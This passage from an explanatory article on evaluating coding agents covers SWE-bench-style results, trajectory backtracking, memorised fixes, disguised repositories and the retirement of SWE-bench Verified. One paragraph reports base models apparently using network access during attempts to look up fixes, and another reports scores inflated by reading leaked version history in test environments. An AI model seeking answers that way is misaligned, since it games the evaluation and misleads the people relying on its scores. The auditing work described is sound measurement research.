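| Submitted | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| No patch | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |
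| Changed exactly the files the human fix changed | 44.92% | 61.05% | 57.42% | 72.09% |

Both base models ran tests in most attempts, but they responded to a failed test with a new edit less than a third of the time. The post-trained versions did so about twice as often. But the base and post-trained models ran in different scaffolds, so the table can't show how much of the difference post-training caused. The low submission rates, for instance, may partly reflect how each scaffold explains submission.

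Finished agents with equal scores can also work quite differently. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 attempts by 38 models. They measure how far the code is from a known correct fix at each step:

distance = 1 − (parts of the fix already in the code / all parts of the fix)

If there are several known fixes, the distance is measured to the nearest one. Suppose the date-parser fix has two parts: accepting the second format and returning a plain date. The distance falls from 1 to 0.5 at step 6 and to 0 at step 11. If an agent undid its first edit after the invoice test failed, the distance would return to 1, which counts as backtracking.

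Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini backtracked about three times as much. Backtracking isn't necessarily a fault, since one of Gemini's reversals uncovered a second bug and led to a complete repair. The same measure could be used to compare base-model checkpoints, although a correct repair that looks unlike every known fix will seem far from the solution.

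### Fixes the model has already seen

SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from 12 public Python projects, and the fixes are public too, so a model may know an answer from pre-training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix after seeing a short piece of the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID number.

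A model can learn a bug fix from a project's code without reading the discussion of the bug. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that training sets usually contain recent copies of each project, which normally still include old fixes. For six common bug-fixing benchmarks, over 85% of the source projects were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and more than half of the fixes were still present in their projects.

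Their test for such leaks suits base models because it only requires them to continue text. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a code snippet that is common in one project but rare elsewhere, and checks whether the model completes it exactly. Several exact completions suggest that the project was in the training data. The evaluator then checks whether the fix was in the project at the model's cutoff date. This can show that the model has probably seen the fix, but not that it remembers it.

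When Wu and colleagues removed the suspect tasks, the success rates of the ten best systems on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original values. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025. The remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, handle that difficulty better by keeping the same bugs and disguising the projects. Their program renames files, classes and functions consistently throughout each project, reorders the code, and rewrites parts of it without changing what it does. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points for the four models tested. Renaming lowered success rates the most, while rewording the bug report made little difference.

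As a control, they disguised 110 newer tasks, created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't itself make bugs harder. But this control is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on the older bugs, and losing a quarter here would have meant only four or five tasks.

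Familiarity with a project can also help an agent that hasn't memorised the fix. In one case, an agent arrived at the same patch in the original project and a disguised version, but needed 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one. Under ASAP's limit of 30 steps, a base model working in an unfamiliar project could run out of steps before it finishes the repair. A checkpoint that has trained on more code from these 12 projects may therefore score higher without being better at repairs in other projects.

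Repeated attempts can also help show whether a model has memorised an answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) assumes that a model will reproduce a memorised solution in every independent session, whereas real problem-solving produces some variety. The bugs that a checkpoint fixes in all eight attempts are a good place to check for memorisation. If all eight patches are nearly identical to the human fix, the model may be reciting it, although a one-line fix may have no sensible alternative.

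A training team has an advantage over outsiders because it can search its own data for the bug fixes, then score each checkpoint separately on bugs whose fixes were in the data and bugs whose fixes weren't. If a checkpoint improves only on the first group, it has probably learned the answers.

### Leaks during the attempt

The test itself can also leak answers, as ASAP's longer prefixes did. The leak is available to every checkpoint, but it can still distort the comparison because a stronger checkpoint may make better use of it.

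A model with internet access could look up the fix. Qin, Huang and colleagues checked for this by searching the commands from all 24,000 attempts by their six base models. The models tried to use the network in 144 attempts (0.6%) and seemed to be looking for a solution in 17 (0.07%). Qwen3-30B-A3B seemed to do so most often, in 9 of its 4,000 attempts. Even if all nine had succeeded only because of the lookup, they would account for 0.23 percentage points of its 7.38% score.

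An audit that searches for network commands can't detect memorised fixes or answers already on the test machine. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found leaked answers of the second kind in SWE-bench Pro. The public test environments included the projects' later version history, and reading it inflated the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. Evaluators should delete this later history before they start.

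### What replaces SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after finding both leaked answers and faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and judged that 59.4% of them, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had serious flaws. Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct fixes or checked for behaviour the task description never mentioned. These flaws limit how high a model can score without having seen the answers, but a base model that fixes a third of the bugs is still far below that limit. A model that has memorised the fixes can pass even the unfair tests.

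OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing.

No single benchmark has become the standard. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep adding recent bugs, which limits leaks, but Chen, Yang and colleagues note that they are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens several SWE-bench versions for memorised tasks and excludes suspect tasks from its headline scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes requiring such checks for any leaderboard, along with a list of the hidden requirements that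 the tests assume and a second score on a cleaner subset.

Newer tests for finished agents are often too hard for base models. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents chains of 5 to 15 large programming requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. The best of nine leading models solved 18.5%, and 38 of the 69 chains were not solved by any model. Most base-model checkpoints would probably score zero, so the test could not rank them.

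To compare checkpoints, a team could instead collect bugs that developers fixed after the training data cutoff. But comparisons on a small set of bugs are noisy. With 100 fresh bugs, eight attempts at each and the same variance as before, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1.5 points. With 500 bugs and eight attempts at each, it is 0.66 points. The team would need 40 attempts at each of the 100 bugs to match that.
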